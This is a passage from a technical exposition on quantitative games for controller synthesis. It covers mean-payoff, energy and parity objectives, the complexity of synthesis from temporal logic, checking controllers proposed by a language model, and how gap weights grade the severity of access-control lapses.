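Asking delays the heaviest weight until the third step, so it is the best choice when λ is below 1/√2, about 0.71. Above that, the agent does best by never closing access. As λ approaches 1, the three sums approach the mean payoffs 2.5, 2 and 2.

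Positional strategies suffice here too. The value of a vertex is the best result its owner can get by choosing an outgoing edge, where an edge's result is (1 − λ) times its weight plus λ times the value of the next vertex. Bertrand and colleagues show that these equations have exactly one solution, because applying them to two different candidates shrinks the distance between the candidates to at most λ times what it was. A player who always takes an edge with the best result plays optimally.

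The discounted sum is finite on every play, so a finite sum does not imply that the agent ever returns to compliance, whereas a finite value in a weighted limit game does.

### Keeping a reserve above zero

In an energy game, the weights are changes to a reserve, such as a battery or a budget. Positive weights add to it and negative ones draw on it. The payoff of a play is the smallest initial credit c ≥ 0 for which

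c + w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁ ≥ 0 for every n.

An optimal strategy minimises the credit needed against the environment's worst play. With that credit, it guarantees that the reserve never falls below zero.

Suppose the access agent has a budget for disruption. Every edge out of C adds 5 to the budget, and the other edges subtract their old weights. An agent that always revokes needs an initial credit of 5 if it starts at X and none if it starts at C, because each round adds 5 and then subtracts 5. An agent that always asks loses 3 per round when the operator is busy, and the environment can repeat that round until any initial credit runs out.

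Energy games are also positionally determined, and if a finite credit suffices at all, |V| · W is enough, where W is now the largest absolute weight. They are closely related to mean-payoff games. According to Bertrand and colleagues, some finite credit suffices from a vertex exactly when the agent can keep the long-run average change at zero or above. In both games, the agent needs a strategy that stops the environment from forcing a cycle with a net loss. The equivalence does not hold for single plays. A play that loses one unit at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and is otherwise neutral, has an average of zero but eventually exhausts any finite credit.

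The condition allows a long lapse after a long quiet period, because it doesn't limit how the agent uses a surplus. If the environment stays at C for 100 steps, the budget grows by 500. After the next opening, the agent can leave access open for 250 steps and then revoke it without overdrawing the budget.

### When the agent must also meet a specification

The specification and the payoff have to be checked together. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which the weights are rewards. The agent chooses once whether to comply forever and earn nothing, or to stop complying and earn 1 per step. Compliance and an average reward of 1 are therefore each achievable, but not together.

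Mean-payoff parity games combine the two demands. Each vertex has a numerical priority, and the agent must ensure that the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is, say, even. Every omega-regular specification can be put in this form by running a suitable automaton alongside the play, and a recurrence property needs only two priorities. Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić (2018) stress in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games* that the agent has to satisfy both conditions, whereas the environment has to defeat only one. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) proves that these games are determined and that both players have optimal strategies. The environment still needs no memory, but the agent may need infinite memory.

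The standard example has two vertices, s and u, and the agent makes every move. From either vertex it can stay or go to the other. Each step at s earns 0 and each step at u earns 1, but the agent must visit s infinitely often. We can think of u as productive work with elevated access rights and s as handing those rights back.

- A positional agent that meets the requirement averages at most 1/2, which it achieves by alternating between s and u. (It could also stay at s for ever, but it would then earn nothing.)
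- An agent with two memory states can spend two steps at u for each step at s, and it averages 2/3.
- An agent that spends 2 steps at u, then 4, then 8, and so on, with one visit to s before each stay, averages 1 in the long run.

In the last case, the agent visits s at only 10 of the first 2,056 positions. It never stops visiting s, but the visits become so rare that they don't affect the average. No finite automaton can achieve this, because with m memory states the play eventually repeats a cycle of at most 2m positions. The cycle must contain s, so the average is at most 1 − 1/(2m).

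The optimal agent satisfies the recurrence property, but the time between its returns grows without bound. In a weighted limit game where every step has weight 1, the same behaviour would have infinite value. Unlike in the earlier example with negative weights, an optimal strategy exists, because the average approaches a limit that a strategy with infinite memory can attain.

An agent needs only finite memory to achieve any value below the optimum, but the amount depends on how close that value is to the optimum. Najib shows that an average of 1 − 1/b in this example takes at least b/2 memory states, so 0.99 needs at least 50 and 0.999 at least 500. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) proves that if some finite-memory strategy is optimal in a mean-payoff parity game, then some positional strategy is optimal too, so achieving the exact optimum requires either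 no memory or infinite memory.

An agent that must keep a reserve cannot reach the exact optimum by returning to s ever more rarely. If we subtract 1 from both weights, an average of 1 becomes the break-even point. Each visit to s then uses one unit of the reserve and time at u adds nothing, so every reserve eventually runs out. If we subtract 0.99 instead, 99 steps at u make up for one visit to s. *Energy Parity Games* (2010) proves that finite memory always suffices when the agent has to keep a reserve and meet a parity condition, although the number of memory states can be exponential in the size of the game's description.

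### Assuming that an event eventually happens

A designer may know that the environment cannot refuse a certain move for ever. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Quantitative Games*, study a simple form of this assumption, in which some edges are marked as fair. A player who visits the start of a fair edge infinitely often must also take that edge infinitely often.

If the constraint applies to the agent, it works like the requirement to visit s. The agent may need infinite memory to get the best average, but finite memory can bring it as close as we like. Anand and colleagues solve such games by replacing each vertex that has fair edges with a small group of vertices, which gives an ordinary mean-payoff game. In this group, the agent can take a very large penalty to leave the vertex for good. Taking the penalty once has no effect on the average, but the average will be bad if the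 agent keeps coming back and taking it again.

If the constraint applies to the environment, the agent can rely on it. Suppose that D in the access game has an additional loop, so that the operator can remain busy. Without a fairness assumption, the environment can stay at D forever, and an agent that asks may never regain compliance. If the edge from D to C is fair, access always closes eventually, but the assumption sets no deadline, so the gaps are unbounded if the loop has positive weight.

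The problem is clearest in energy games. Anand and colleagues consider an environment vertex with a loop that drains one unit and a fair edge to a vertex where the reserve is safe. The environment can exhaust any starting credit by going round the loop enough times, but it must eventually take the fair edge, and a larger credit would have lasted until then. Neither player has a winning strategy, because the agent cannot fix a sufficient credit in advance and the environment cannot fix a delay that exhausts every credit. In general, the fairness assumption does not change the set of vertices from which the agent can guarantee a reserve. Fair mean-payoff games remain determined, and in this example the finite drain does not affect the average.

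### Leaving choices until run time

The usual solution of a game stores one move per vertex, even where several would be safe. But a controller may learn only during operation that a door is blocked or that another move has become preferable. In *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) therefore compute, for every edge the agent can take, the smallest reserve with which it can take that edge and still avoid running out later. Their template permits an edge whenever the current reserve is at least this threshold.

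With the disruption budget above, the template for X is:

| Reserve at X | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | revoke |
| 7 | revoke, leave open |
| 8 or more | revoke, leave open, ask |

These thresholds equal the three costs compared at X in the inner computation of the weighted limit game. If the agent has 9 units and asks a busy operator, it returns to C with 1. When someone opens access again, it has 6 and must revoke. The agent can choose freely among the permitted moves, for example by asking the operator only during office hours, and its reserve will never fall below zero.

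Anand and colleagues prove that the template for an energy game permits every winning strategy. For mean-payoff games, the template permits every winning strategy with finite memory, and every strategy it permits wins. The template also remains valid if some edges become unavailable, as long as each agent vertex keeps an edge with the lowest threshold. The access agent could therefore lose contact with the operator without the template having to be recomputed. If the agent lost the right to revoke, no reserve would be enough, because the operator might always be busy.

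To add a specification, the method marks some edges as forbidden and others as usable only finitely often. If every lowest-threshold edge at some vertex is marked, the algorithm removes those edges and recomputes the thresholds. The strategies it finds are correct, but it can miss vertices from which the agent could win. Anand and colleagues tested it on 245 game graphs with persistence conditions, choosing at random the vertices that the agent eventually had to avoid. When these vertices made up 25, 50 and 75 per cent of each graph, the algorithm missed some winning vertices in 10, 30 and 28 graphs respectively. The combined templates have no mark for edges that the agent must take infinitely often, so they suit safety and persistence properties better than recurrence.

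### Several agents and several averages

The logic in Najib's paper describes what a group of agents can enforce together, whatever everyone else does. In one example, two warehouse robots must jointly carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay, serving both bays infinitely often. Each bay supplies its own production line. A delivery gives its line a reward of 4, and a failed attempt gives both lines −1. Other traffic can block an attempt, but the aisle is always clear for the next one.

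If the robots alternate between the bays and the environment blocks them whenever it can, each line gains 4 and loses 2 in every six steps, an average net gain of 1/3 per step. No joint strategy guarantees both lines more than 1/3. The robots need two memory states to remember which bay they served last.

The proof treats the coalition as a single controller because all its members see the whole history. It does not cover agents with private information or random choices. Like any mean payoff, the guarantee concerns rates, so a bound on average spending does not limit total spending. Najib leaves open whether any algorithm can decide such games when agents with unlimited memory must meet a specification and several averages at once.

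### The payoffs compared

Memory in this table means what an optimal agent must remember beyond the current vertex. In the two rows for parity conditions, the vertex includes the state of the specification's automaton.

| Payoff | What it bounds | What it leaves out | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap weight | the heaviest stretch before the next compliant prefix | how often gaps occur | finite |
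| Mean payoff | the long-run average | every finite beginning; compliance | none |
| Discounted sum | a total in which early weights count more | most of what happens late; compliance | none |
| Energy | the lowest level of a reserve | how the agent spends a surplus; compliance | none |
| Mean payoff with a parity condition | the long-run average of an agent that meets the specification | the time between returns to compliance | possibly infinite; finite for any weaker bound |
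| Energy with a parity condition | the lowest reserve of an agent that meets the specification | the weight of any single lapse | finite, possibly exponential |

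## How hard are these controllers to compute?

Solving a weighted limit game takes polynomial time in the sizes of the arena and the DFA. But engineers usually write their rules as formulas, which an algorithm must first convert into a DFA. For rules in temporal logic, this conversion can take far longer than solving the game.

### From a formula to an automaton

LTL describes sequences with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". LTLf uses the same operators for finite sequences, so an LTLf formula can define the set K. The DFA that recognises K may be enormous even when the formula is short.

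Suppose the file agent may share a file only with an account that someone approved earlier. Each account number has n bits, which appear one at a time in the sequence of labels after "approve" or "share". The sequence ends with "share" and an account number. K contains the sequences in which that number also followed an earlier "approve". An LTLf formula can require an "approve" such that, for each i from 1 to n, the i-th bit after it equals the i-th bit after "share". The formula's length grows roughly with the square of n.

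A DFA for K needs a different state for every possible set of approved accounts. If two sets differ, some account belongs to only one of them, and sharing with that account is compliant in one case but not in the other. With n-bit account numbers, there are 2ⁿ accounts and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, so the DFA needs more than four billion states when n is five.

A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts if at least one run accepts. It needs only about 2ⁿ states here, because it can guess at some "approve" that this is the number that will matter, and store only those n bits. In general, as Aminof and colleagues recall, an LTLf formula has a nondeterministic automaton of exponential size and a DFA of doubly exponential size. A game needs the DFA, because the environment could wait for the nondeterministic automaton's guess and then make it wrong.

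Synthesis from LTL and synthesis from LTLf are both 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve them in time 2^(2^p), where p is a polynomial in the length of the formula, and that every other problem solvable within such a bound reduces to them. No algorithm solves either problem in exponential time on all formulas, because it is proven that algorithms can solve more problems in doubly exponential time than in exponential time.

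In practice, LTLf is the easier of the two. One can determinise an automaton on finite sequences by using sets of its states as the states of the DFA, and good tools exist for this. Determinising automata on infinite sequences requires much more intricate constructions. Aminof and colleagues call this step a major performance obstacle that has held back applications of reactive synthesis.

### Building the arena from DFAs

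LTLf+ avoids that step. Its formulas combine the four prefix conditions, each applied to an LTLf formula, so the algorithm can build a DFA for each LTLf formula and run the DFAs side by side. Three rules with DFAs of 2, 2 and 10 states give a combined automaton of at most 40 states. The agent's goal is then a logical combination of conditions on which accepting states the play visits infinitely often. An existing algorithm solves such games in time that grows polynomially with the size of the arena but exponentially with the number of conditions.

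The individual DFAs can still be doubly exponential, so synthesis from LTLf+ remains 2EXPTIME-complete. PPLTL+ gives smaller DFAs because its formulas describe the past, using the operators "yesterday" and "since". For example, a link is outstanding if there has been no "revoke" since some "share". Whether this is true now depends only on the current label and on whether it was true one step ago. A DFA can therefore store one bit for each part of the formula, so a formula with s parts needs at most about 2ˢ states. Running several of these DFAs together adds their exponents, so the result is still only exponential.

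Aminof and colleagues prove that synthesis from PPLTL+ is EXPTIME-complete, even though PPLTL+ can express everything that LTL can. This lower complexity helps only if the rule has a short description in terms of the past. The rule about approved accounts has no such description, because its DFA needs 2^(2ⁿ) states and any past formula for it therefore has length at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

### Cheaper kinds of specification

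Restricting the specifications that the engineer may write also reduces the computation. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced the best-known restriction, GR(1), in 2006. A GR(1) specification lists the moves that each side may make in each state. It also requires that if certain conditions on the environment hold infinitely often, certain goals of the agent also hold infinitely often. In the access game, a specification might require that if the operator is free infinitely often, access is closed infinitely often.

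Each condition in such a specification refers only to the current state or to the current and next states. The rules for moves therefore define the arena directly, without determinisation, and three nested loops solve the game in about N³ time, where N is the number of states. But N is exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables that describe a state, and 30 variables already give about a billion states. If a rule depends on older history, the engineer has to add variables to record it. The rule about approved accounts would need one variable per account, which would make the number of states doubly exponential again.

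*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications restricted to safety properties, guarantee properties and their combinations. A rule such as "never leak the file, and at some point close the link you inherited" belongs to this class. Such specifications are common, making up 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue and 13 of the 25 formulas in another collection from the literature.

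The automata for such rules are weak, meaning every run eventually stays among accepting states or among rejecting states. Once the automaton exists, solving the game takes linear time. De Giacomo and colleagues also use symbolic algorithms, which represent whole sets of states with logical formulas instead of listing the states one by one. In their experiments, synthesis performed about as well as it does for plain LTLf. The worst case is still doubly exponential because the DFAs must be built first.

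A recurrence property is outside this class, but it needs only one DFA, so a weighted limit game also avoids the hard determinisation step. The game is still slow to solve when that DFA is large, because the running time contains the factor |Q|², which is more than 2⁶⁴ for five-bit account numbers.

### Why mean-payoff games looked hard

Mean-payoff games have no specification to translate, but for decades nobody could solve them in polynomial time. Positional strategies suffice, but a game with 50 agent vertices and two edges at each has 2⁵⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁵.

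We can check a single strategy in polynomial time. We delete the edges the agent does not use, which leaves a graph where only the environment has choices, and look for the reachable cycle with the highest mean weight. Whether the agent can keep the average at or below some number is therefore a problem in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. It is also in coNP, because a strategy of the environment proves a "no" in the same way. Dorfman and Zwick remark that very few simple combinatorial problems were known to be in both classes but had no known polynomial algorithm.

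Ohlmann (2026), in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, lists the best bounds known in March 2026. For n vertices, m edges and a largest absolute weight of W, they were:

- O(n · m · W · log W), which is fast only if the weights are small.
- O(m · 2^(n/2) · log W), for the best deterministic method that tolerates large weights.
- 2^O(√(n log n)) · log W, for a method that makes random choices.

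The first bound is a problem for designers who use very large penalties to represent hard rules. A penalty of 10²⁰ has only 21 digits, but it multiplies the bound by 10²⁰. The algorithm for weighted limit games doesn't have this problem, because its number of arithmetic operations does not depend on W.

### The algorithms of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes them as solving 372 major open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, lists a group of papers on quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Quasipolynomial time, which is n raised to a power of log n, grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^(n/2). Such algorithms had existed for parity games since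 2017 but were new for mean-payoff games.

Soleymani and Farina (2026) independently reached the same kind of bound with a more general method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. One can approximate the values of a discounted game by repeatedly applying the game's equations to a guess, but if the discount factor is very close to 1, the number of repetitions can be exponential in the input length.

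Their algorithm instead encloses the solution in a cube with one dimension per unknown. In each round, for every dimension, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards by an eighth of the side length. To choose a face that can move without cutting off the solution, the algorithm splits the unknowns into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each half while holding the other fixed. This gives hints about which face to move, but they are reliable only when the solution lies extremely close to a face. Boosting, a machine-learning technique, combines many such hints in a weighted vote that is reliable enough to shrink the cube.

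The running time is log(1/ε)^O(log² d) for d unknowns and a permitted error of ε. The result applies to any system of equations where applying the equations to two guesses never increases the largest coordinate-wise difference between them. OpenAI's algorithms also rely on monotonicity, which means that raising one vertex's value in the equations never lowers another's.

These bounds matter more for theory than for the size of game an engineer can solve. When log(1/ε) is polynomial in d, Soleymani and Farina's bound becomes exp(O(log³ d)). If we set every hidden constant to 1, this is about e³³⁰ for 1,000 vertices, hardly better than the e³⁴⁷ of the older deterministic bound 2^(n/2). Under the same assumption, the older randomised bound is about e⁵⁸.

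In November 2026, Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are turn-based games where chance may also make some of the moves. Deterministic mean-payoff games and parity games both reduce to these games, by reductions that Soleymani and Farina summarise, so they can also be solved in polynomial time. Several papers from October 2026, including Dorfman and Zwick's, still describe solving mean-payoff games in polynomial time as an open problem because they predate this result.

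In the same month, OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) explains that such an algorithm would also solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it were combinatorial, a broad class that includes many pivoting methods, which improve a solution by moving from one candidate to the next. The classical pivoting method, the simplex method, moves along the edges of a polytope. OpenAI also proved that some polytopes have no short path along their edges between certain corners, so no traditional simplex method can run in polynomial time, as Huiberts points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

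Synthesis from LTL can still take a lot of computation. The usual method turns the formula into a parity game and then solves the game. Solving it now takes time polynomial in the size of the game, but that size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### An earlier claim about parity games

A year earlier, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) claimed an algorithm that solves parity games in time O(n² · (n + m)), but a game with four vertices shows that the algorithm is wrong. Other researchers did not take up the claim. Soleymani and Farina, for instance, say only that parity games can be solved in quasipolynomial time.

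The players are called Even and Odd, and the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often decides the winner. Odd makes every move:

| Vertex | Priority | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | b |
| b | 2 | c |
| c | 2 | b, e |
| e | 0 | a |

Even wins every play. If a play visits e infinitely often, the deciding priority is 0. Otherwise it eventually alternates between b and c, and the deciding priority is 2.

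The algorithm first looks for vertices that Odd wins. It starts with a, the only vertex with an odd priority, and finds that Odd can reach a from all four vertices. It would discard a if Even could force the play from there through e, whose priority is lower. Even cannot, because Odd can always go from c back to b. The algorithm therefore keeps a and assigns all four vertices to Odd. This is wrong because Odd can avoid e or return to a, but not both.

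Parity games do have a polynomial algorithm, then, but it comes from the work on stochastic games.

### Games with slightly random weights

Engineers knew long before these results that policy iteration solves most mean-payoff games quickly. This method starts with any positional strategy, evaluates it, switches to a better edge wherever one exists, and repeats. However, it takes very many rounds on some specially constructed games.

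Smoothed analysis measures how fragile such bad cases are. An adversary chooses the graph and the weights, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a small independent random amount is then added to each weight. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, prove that variants of policy iteration then take polynomial time on average, whatever the adversary chose. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, independently obtained smoothed polynomial bounds for games on any graph. Their 2024 result covered only games in which every vertex has the same value, and a broader claim from 2011 had been retracted.

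Asadi and colleagues stress that they bound the expected time, which is a stronger result than showing that the algorithm is fast with high probability. A high-probability bound is often enough for algorithms that make random choices, because one can restart an unlucky run. In smoothed analysis the randomness is in the game's weights, and restarting the algorithm would not change them.

The result helps designers whose weights are only estimates. If no weight changes by more than δ, the average of any play changes by at most δ, so a strategy optimal for the altered weights is within 2δ of optimal for the original ones. The result helps less when the exact weights matter, as in the standard translation of a parity game into a mean-payoff game, which gives priority p the weight (−n)^p. After scaling, the weights for low priorities are so small that even slight noise outweighs them. The noise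 would have to be exponentially small to preserve their effect, and the bound grows as the noise shrinks.

### Knowing the value is not knowing the strategy

In the access game, the environment can force a long-run average of at least 2 from every vertex, and the agent can keep it from going above 2. All four vertices therefore have the value 2. At X, the agent can revoke access, ask the operator or leave access open, and each move leads to a vertex of value 2. Yet an agent that always revokes averages 2.5, so we can't identify this mistake from the values alone.

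Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies in a mean-payoff game when the correct value of every vertex is given is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. If one player's optimal strategy is also given, finding the other player's remains as hard. In a discounted game, by contrast, knowing the values makes optimal strategies easy to find.

The proof takes an arbitrary game and constructs related games whose vertices all have value 0. Since these values are known in advance, a method for recovering strategies from values would have to find the strategies without any help from them. A polynomial number of calls to such a method would be enough to solve the original game.

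The theorem is about relative difficulty, so it still holds after the polynomial algorithm of November 2026. Recovering strategies is now easy because solving the games is easy. A program that computes values can still be used to find a strategy, by deleting an agent's edge, recomputing the values, and restoring the edge only if some value got worse. This requires solving many altered games, so a table of values for the original game is not enough.

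### Lower bounds that lost their support

Some results about the difficulty of games rest on unproved assumptions. One was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which said that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm that runs in about 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)) time. This also refuted SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis.

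Two groups of bounds for graph games are affected. The first includes a bound for Rabin games, in which the agent has k pairs of vertex sets and must, for at least one pair, visit the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues showed in 2024 that, if ETH holds, no algorithm solves these games in time 2^o(k log k) times a polynomial in the number of vertices. Similar bounds for Muller games and for games with several parity conditions also relied on ETH. The second group concerns games in which the agent must meet several recurrence goals at once. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues used SETH in 2016 to argue that the basic algorithm for these games is essentially optimal on sparse graphs with small goal sets.

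These bounds might still be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes this point about the consequences of the two hypotheses in general, and adds that the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. Rabin games are still NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for them would imply P = NP. The 2EXPTIME bound for LTL and LTLf is unaffected because it did not depend on ETH.

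### Checking a controller that a model wrote

Worst-case bounds describe the hardest specifications, but many useful rules have small controllers. Instead of computing such a controller, one can have a language model try to guess it. The model doesn't have to be reliable, as long as a separate program checks the result.

For this to work, the model has to write the controller as a finite automaton, or as code with a known finite set of states. The checker combines the controller with the arena and the DFA. In the resulting graph the agent's moves are fixed, so only the environment has choices. For a weighted limit game, the check then has two steps:

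1. Search for a reachable cycle that contains no compliant vertex. If there is one, the environment can keep the play on it for ever, and the checker returns it as a counterexample.
2. If there is none, the stretches between compliant vertices contain no cycles. Find the heaviest of them. Its weight is the value of the controller.

Both steps take time linear in the size of the combined graph. Suppose a model proposes a controller for the access game that always asks the operator. The vertices X, H and D form no cycle, and the heaviest path back to C weighs 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, so the checker has proved that no gap will weigh more than 8. If the model had proposed leaving access open, the checker would have returned the loop at X, which the model could use as a counterexample in its next attempt.

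The check does not show that 8 is the best possible value. Proving that a value is optimal also requires a strategy for the environment. Given the environment's optimal strategy, the same kind of search over the agent's remaining choices confirms that no controller can do better than 5. The controller that always revokes achieves 5, so it and the environment strategy together certify that 5 is optimal, regardless of who or what produced them. Showing that no controller exists also requires an environment strategy, since a model may fail to find a controller even when there is one.

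SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for reactive synthesis tools, applies the same principle to conventional programs. Tools in its synthesis tracks must output a circuit, which a model checker verifies against the specification.

Checking a controller against a formula usually takes less computation than synthesising one. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for LTL and for PPLTL+, so it needs only polynomial memory in the length of the formula. For LTLf+, Aminof and colleagues show that it is EXPSPACE-complete and can need exponential memory. A language that makes the arena easier to build can therefore make an existing controller harder to check. The size of the controller also matters, because for some formulas every correct controller is doubly exponential, so no model could write one down to be checked.

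## Can the value of a game rank how severe a lapse was?

A checker can prove that no gap will weigh more than 8 if the agent always asks the operator. This bound covers everything the controller might do, but after an incident people usually want to know whether one particular lapse was worse than another, such as last month's. Gap weights are an obvious candidate for a grade because they give each lapse a number. How well a weight grades severity depends on what the weights stand for and which other lapses we compare it with.

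### Four runs of the access game

A run is the one play that an agent and its environment actually produce. All four runs start at C with access closed, and someone opens access on the first move.

1. The agent revokes access at once, and nobody opens it again.
2. The agent revokes access at once, but someone reopens it every time, for ever.
3. The agent asks the operator, who is busy and closes access late. Nobody opens it again.
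4. The agent leaves access open for ever.

| Run | Weights in order | Heaviest gap | Long-run average | Discounted sum, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, then always 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 5 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3, 4, then always 0 | 8 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0, then always 2 | ∞ | 2 | 18 |

Runs 1 and 2 have gaps of weight 0 + 5 = 5, and run 3 has one gap of weight 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. In run 4, no compliant prefix follows the first one, so the value is infinite. Runs 1 and 3 have finite totals of 5 and 8, so their averages tend to 0 as the number of steps grows. Run 2 adds 5 every two steps, for an average of 2.5, and run 4 adds 2 every step, for an average of 2.

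The discounted sums leave out the factor 1 − λ, as do Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Language Automata*. The factor would divide all four numbers by ten without changing their order. The calculations are:

- Run 1: 0.9 · 5 = 4.5
- Run 2: 4.5 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 4.5 / 0.19 ≈ 23.7
- Run 3: 0.9 · 1 + 0.81 · 3 + 0.729 · 4 ≈ 6.2
- Run 4: 2 · (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 · 9 = 18

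The worst run is run 4, where access never closes, under the gap value, while it is run 2, where access always closes at once, under the other two payoffs. One revocation weighs more than two steps of exposure, so the total for run 2 is always at least as high as the total for run 4, and any discount factor gives the same result. The gap value gives a different result because it resets to zero at each return to compliance.

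They also rank runs 1 and 3 differently. The average is the same for both because each contains a single lapse. The gap value and the discounted sum at λ = 0.9 both rank run 3, the delayed closing, as worse. But when λ is below about 0.69, the discounted sum reverses this order because the heavy weights in run 3 come late. At λ = 0.5 the four sums are 2.5, 3.3, 1.75 and 2, so leaving access open for ever counts as less severe than closing it at once.

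Finally, the gap value cannot tell run 1 from run 2, although one contains a single exposure and the other infinitely many.

### The same decision can produce different grades

The value of a controller is the worst value the environment can force against it. Runs 1 and 2 follow the controller that always revokes, which has value 5, and run 3 follows the one that always asks, which has value 8. Each run has the same value as its controller only because the environment's moves were the worst possible for that controller. If the operator had been free in run 3, the gap would have weighed 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The agent would have made the same decision, but its grade would have been lower than any controller can guarantee.

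A harmless run can also come from a bad controller. Suppose an agent revokes access after the first exposure but leaves it open forever after the second, so its controller has infinite value. If nobody opens access a second time, the controller produces run 1 and gets a 5.

Henzinger and colleagues use two separate functions to value an implementation. One gives a value to each run, and the other combines the values of all the runs the implementation can produce. The second function can take the worst case, the best case or an expectation.

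Suppose someone keeps reopening access, and each time the operator is busy with probability p. If the agent always asks, a gap weighs 8 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its expected weight is 2 + 6p. This is below the 5 for revoking whenever the operator is busy less than half the time. But the expected value of a whole run is 8 for every p above zero, because over infinitely many requests the agent will almost surely meet a busy operator. "Expected severity" could mean either number, but asking can look better than revoking only if it means the expected weight of a single gap.

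The choice also affects whether the answer is computable. If the specification's automaton is nondeterministic, one behaviour can have several values, and a second function has to combine them. For long-run averages, Henzinger and colleagues show that the answer can be computed in polynomial time if both functions take the maximum or both take the expectation. If one takes the maximum and the other the minimum, no algorithm works in every case.

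### What the record of a run can show

A log covers finitely many steps, but the value is defined for an infinite play. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, address the same problem for software that advises a running system on its next action. They give each finite prefix the best value that any infinite continuation could still achieve. Higher values are better in their setting, so this number never rises as the run goes on. With gap weights, lower values are better, so the number would be the lowest value still possible, which never falls.

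For run 3 the numbers develop as follows:

| Latest event | Heaviest stretch so far | Lowest value still possible | Highest value still possible if the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, at C | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| someone opens access | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| the agent asks the operator | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| the operator is busy | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| access closes | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The second column can be computed from the log and the weights alone, while the third also requires the arena. After someone opens access, the lowest-weight way back is through a free operator, with a weight of 1 + 1. If the operator is busy, the only remaining move weighs 4, so the value is already certain to be at least 8 even though access has not yet closed. The last column also requires knowledge of the controller. Without it, the highest possible value is infinite in every row, because the agent might leave access open the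 next time.

A log alone therefore gives a lower bound on the value of the run, and also on the value of the controller, which is at least as high as the value of any of its runs.

In run 4 this bound keeps growing but never reaches the true value, which is infinite. After 1,000 moves the log contains a stretch of weight 1,998. An agent that revoked access on the next move would have left the same log up to that point, and its run could have the value 2,003, so no log of this game can be used to establish that a run's value is infinite.

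An observer who knows more than the log records can sometimes infer a value. If the play enters a vertex with no path back to compliance, such as Leak in the file agent's game, the value is infinite from then on. Fisman and Sudit give a similar example, in which a single step cuts the best achievable value from about 120 to about 10 because the run cannot leave the part of the graph it has entered. An observer who knows the agent's program can also track its memory. If the agent loops at X and returns to an earlier memory state, it will repeat the same loop for ever, because the environment has no move there.

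### Ties and reversals

The value is a supremum, so it does not measure how often lapses occur. An agent with a thousand gaps of weight 5 gets a better grade than an agent with one gap of weight 8.

The scale is even cruder at the top, because all permanent violations have the value ∞. If the file in run 4 contained medical records, and leaving it open weighed 200 per step instead of 2, the value would still be ∞. An infinite value also doesn't distinguish agents that violate the recurrence property from agents that satisfy it. The agent that waits one step longer at every exposure satisfies the property, but its run has infinite value if the exposures never stop.

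The grade also depends on K itself, as Murano and colleagues point out, and this dependence can reverse a ranking. Let K′ be the variant of K that counts only every second visit to C as compliant. K′ has the same limit as K, so the same plays win.

| Run | Value with K | Value with K′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | ∞ | ∞ |

Run 2 is at C at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. With K′, only its second, fourth and sixth visits count, so a gap runs from position 2 to position 6 and weighs 0 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. In run 3, the late closing is the second visit to C and ends the gap of weight 8. The play then stays at C and adds no weight. Run 2 is therefore less severe than run 3 with K but more severe with K′, although the agents' behaviour is the same.

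We could read K′ as an audit rule in which an auditor signs off every second closing, and the agent is officially back in compliance only then. If the auditor signs off every m-th closing, run 2 has the value 5m and the other three runs keep their values. A designer who cares about frequency could use this deliberately, but the value is then the combined weight of m lapses. Two teams whose rules permit the same behaviour cannot compare their grades unless they also agree on K.

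### What the weights have to mean

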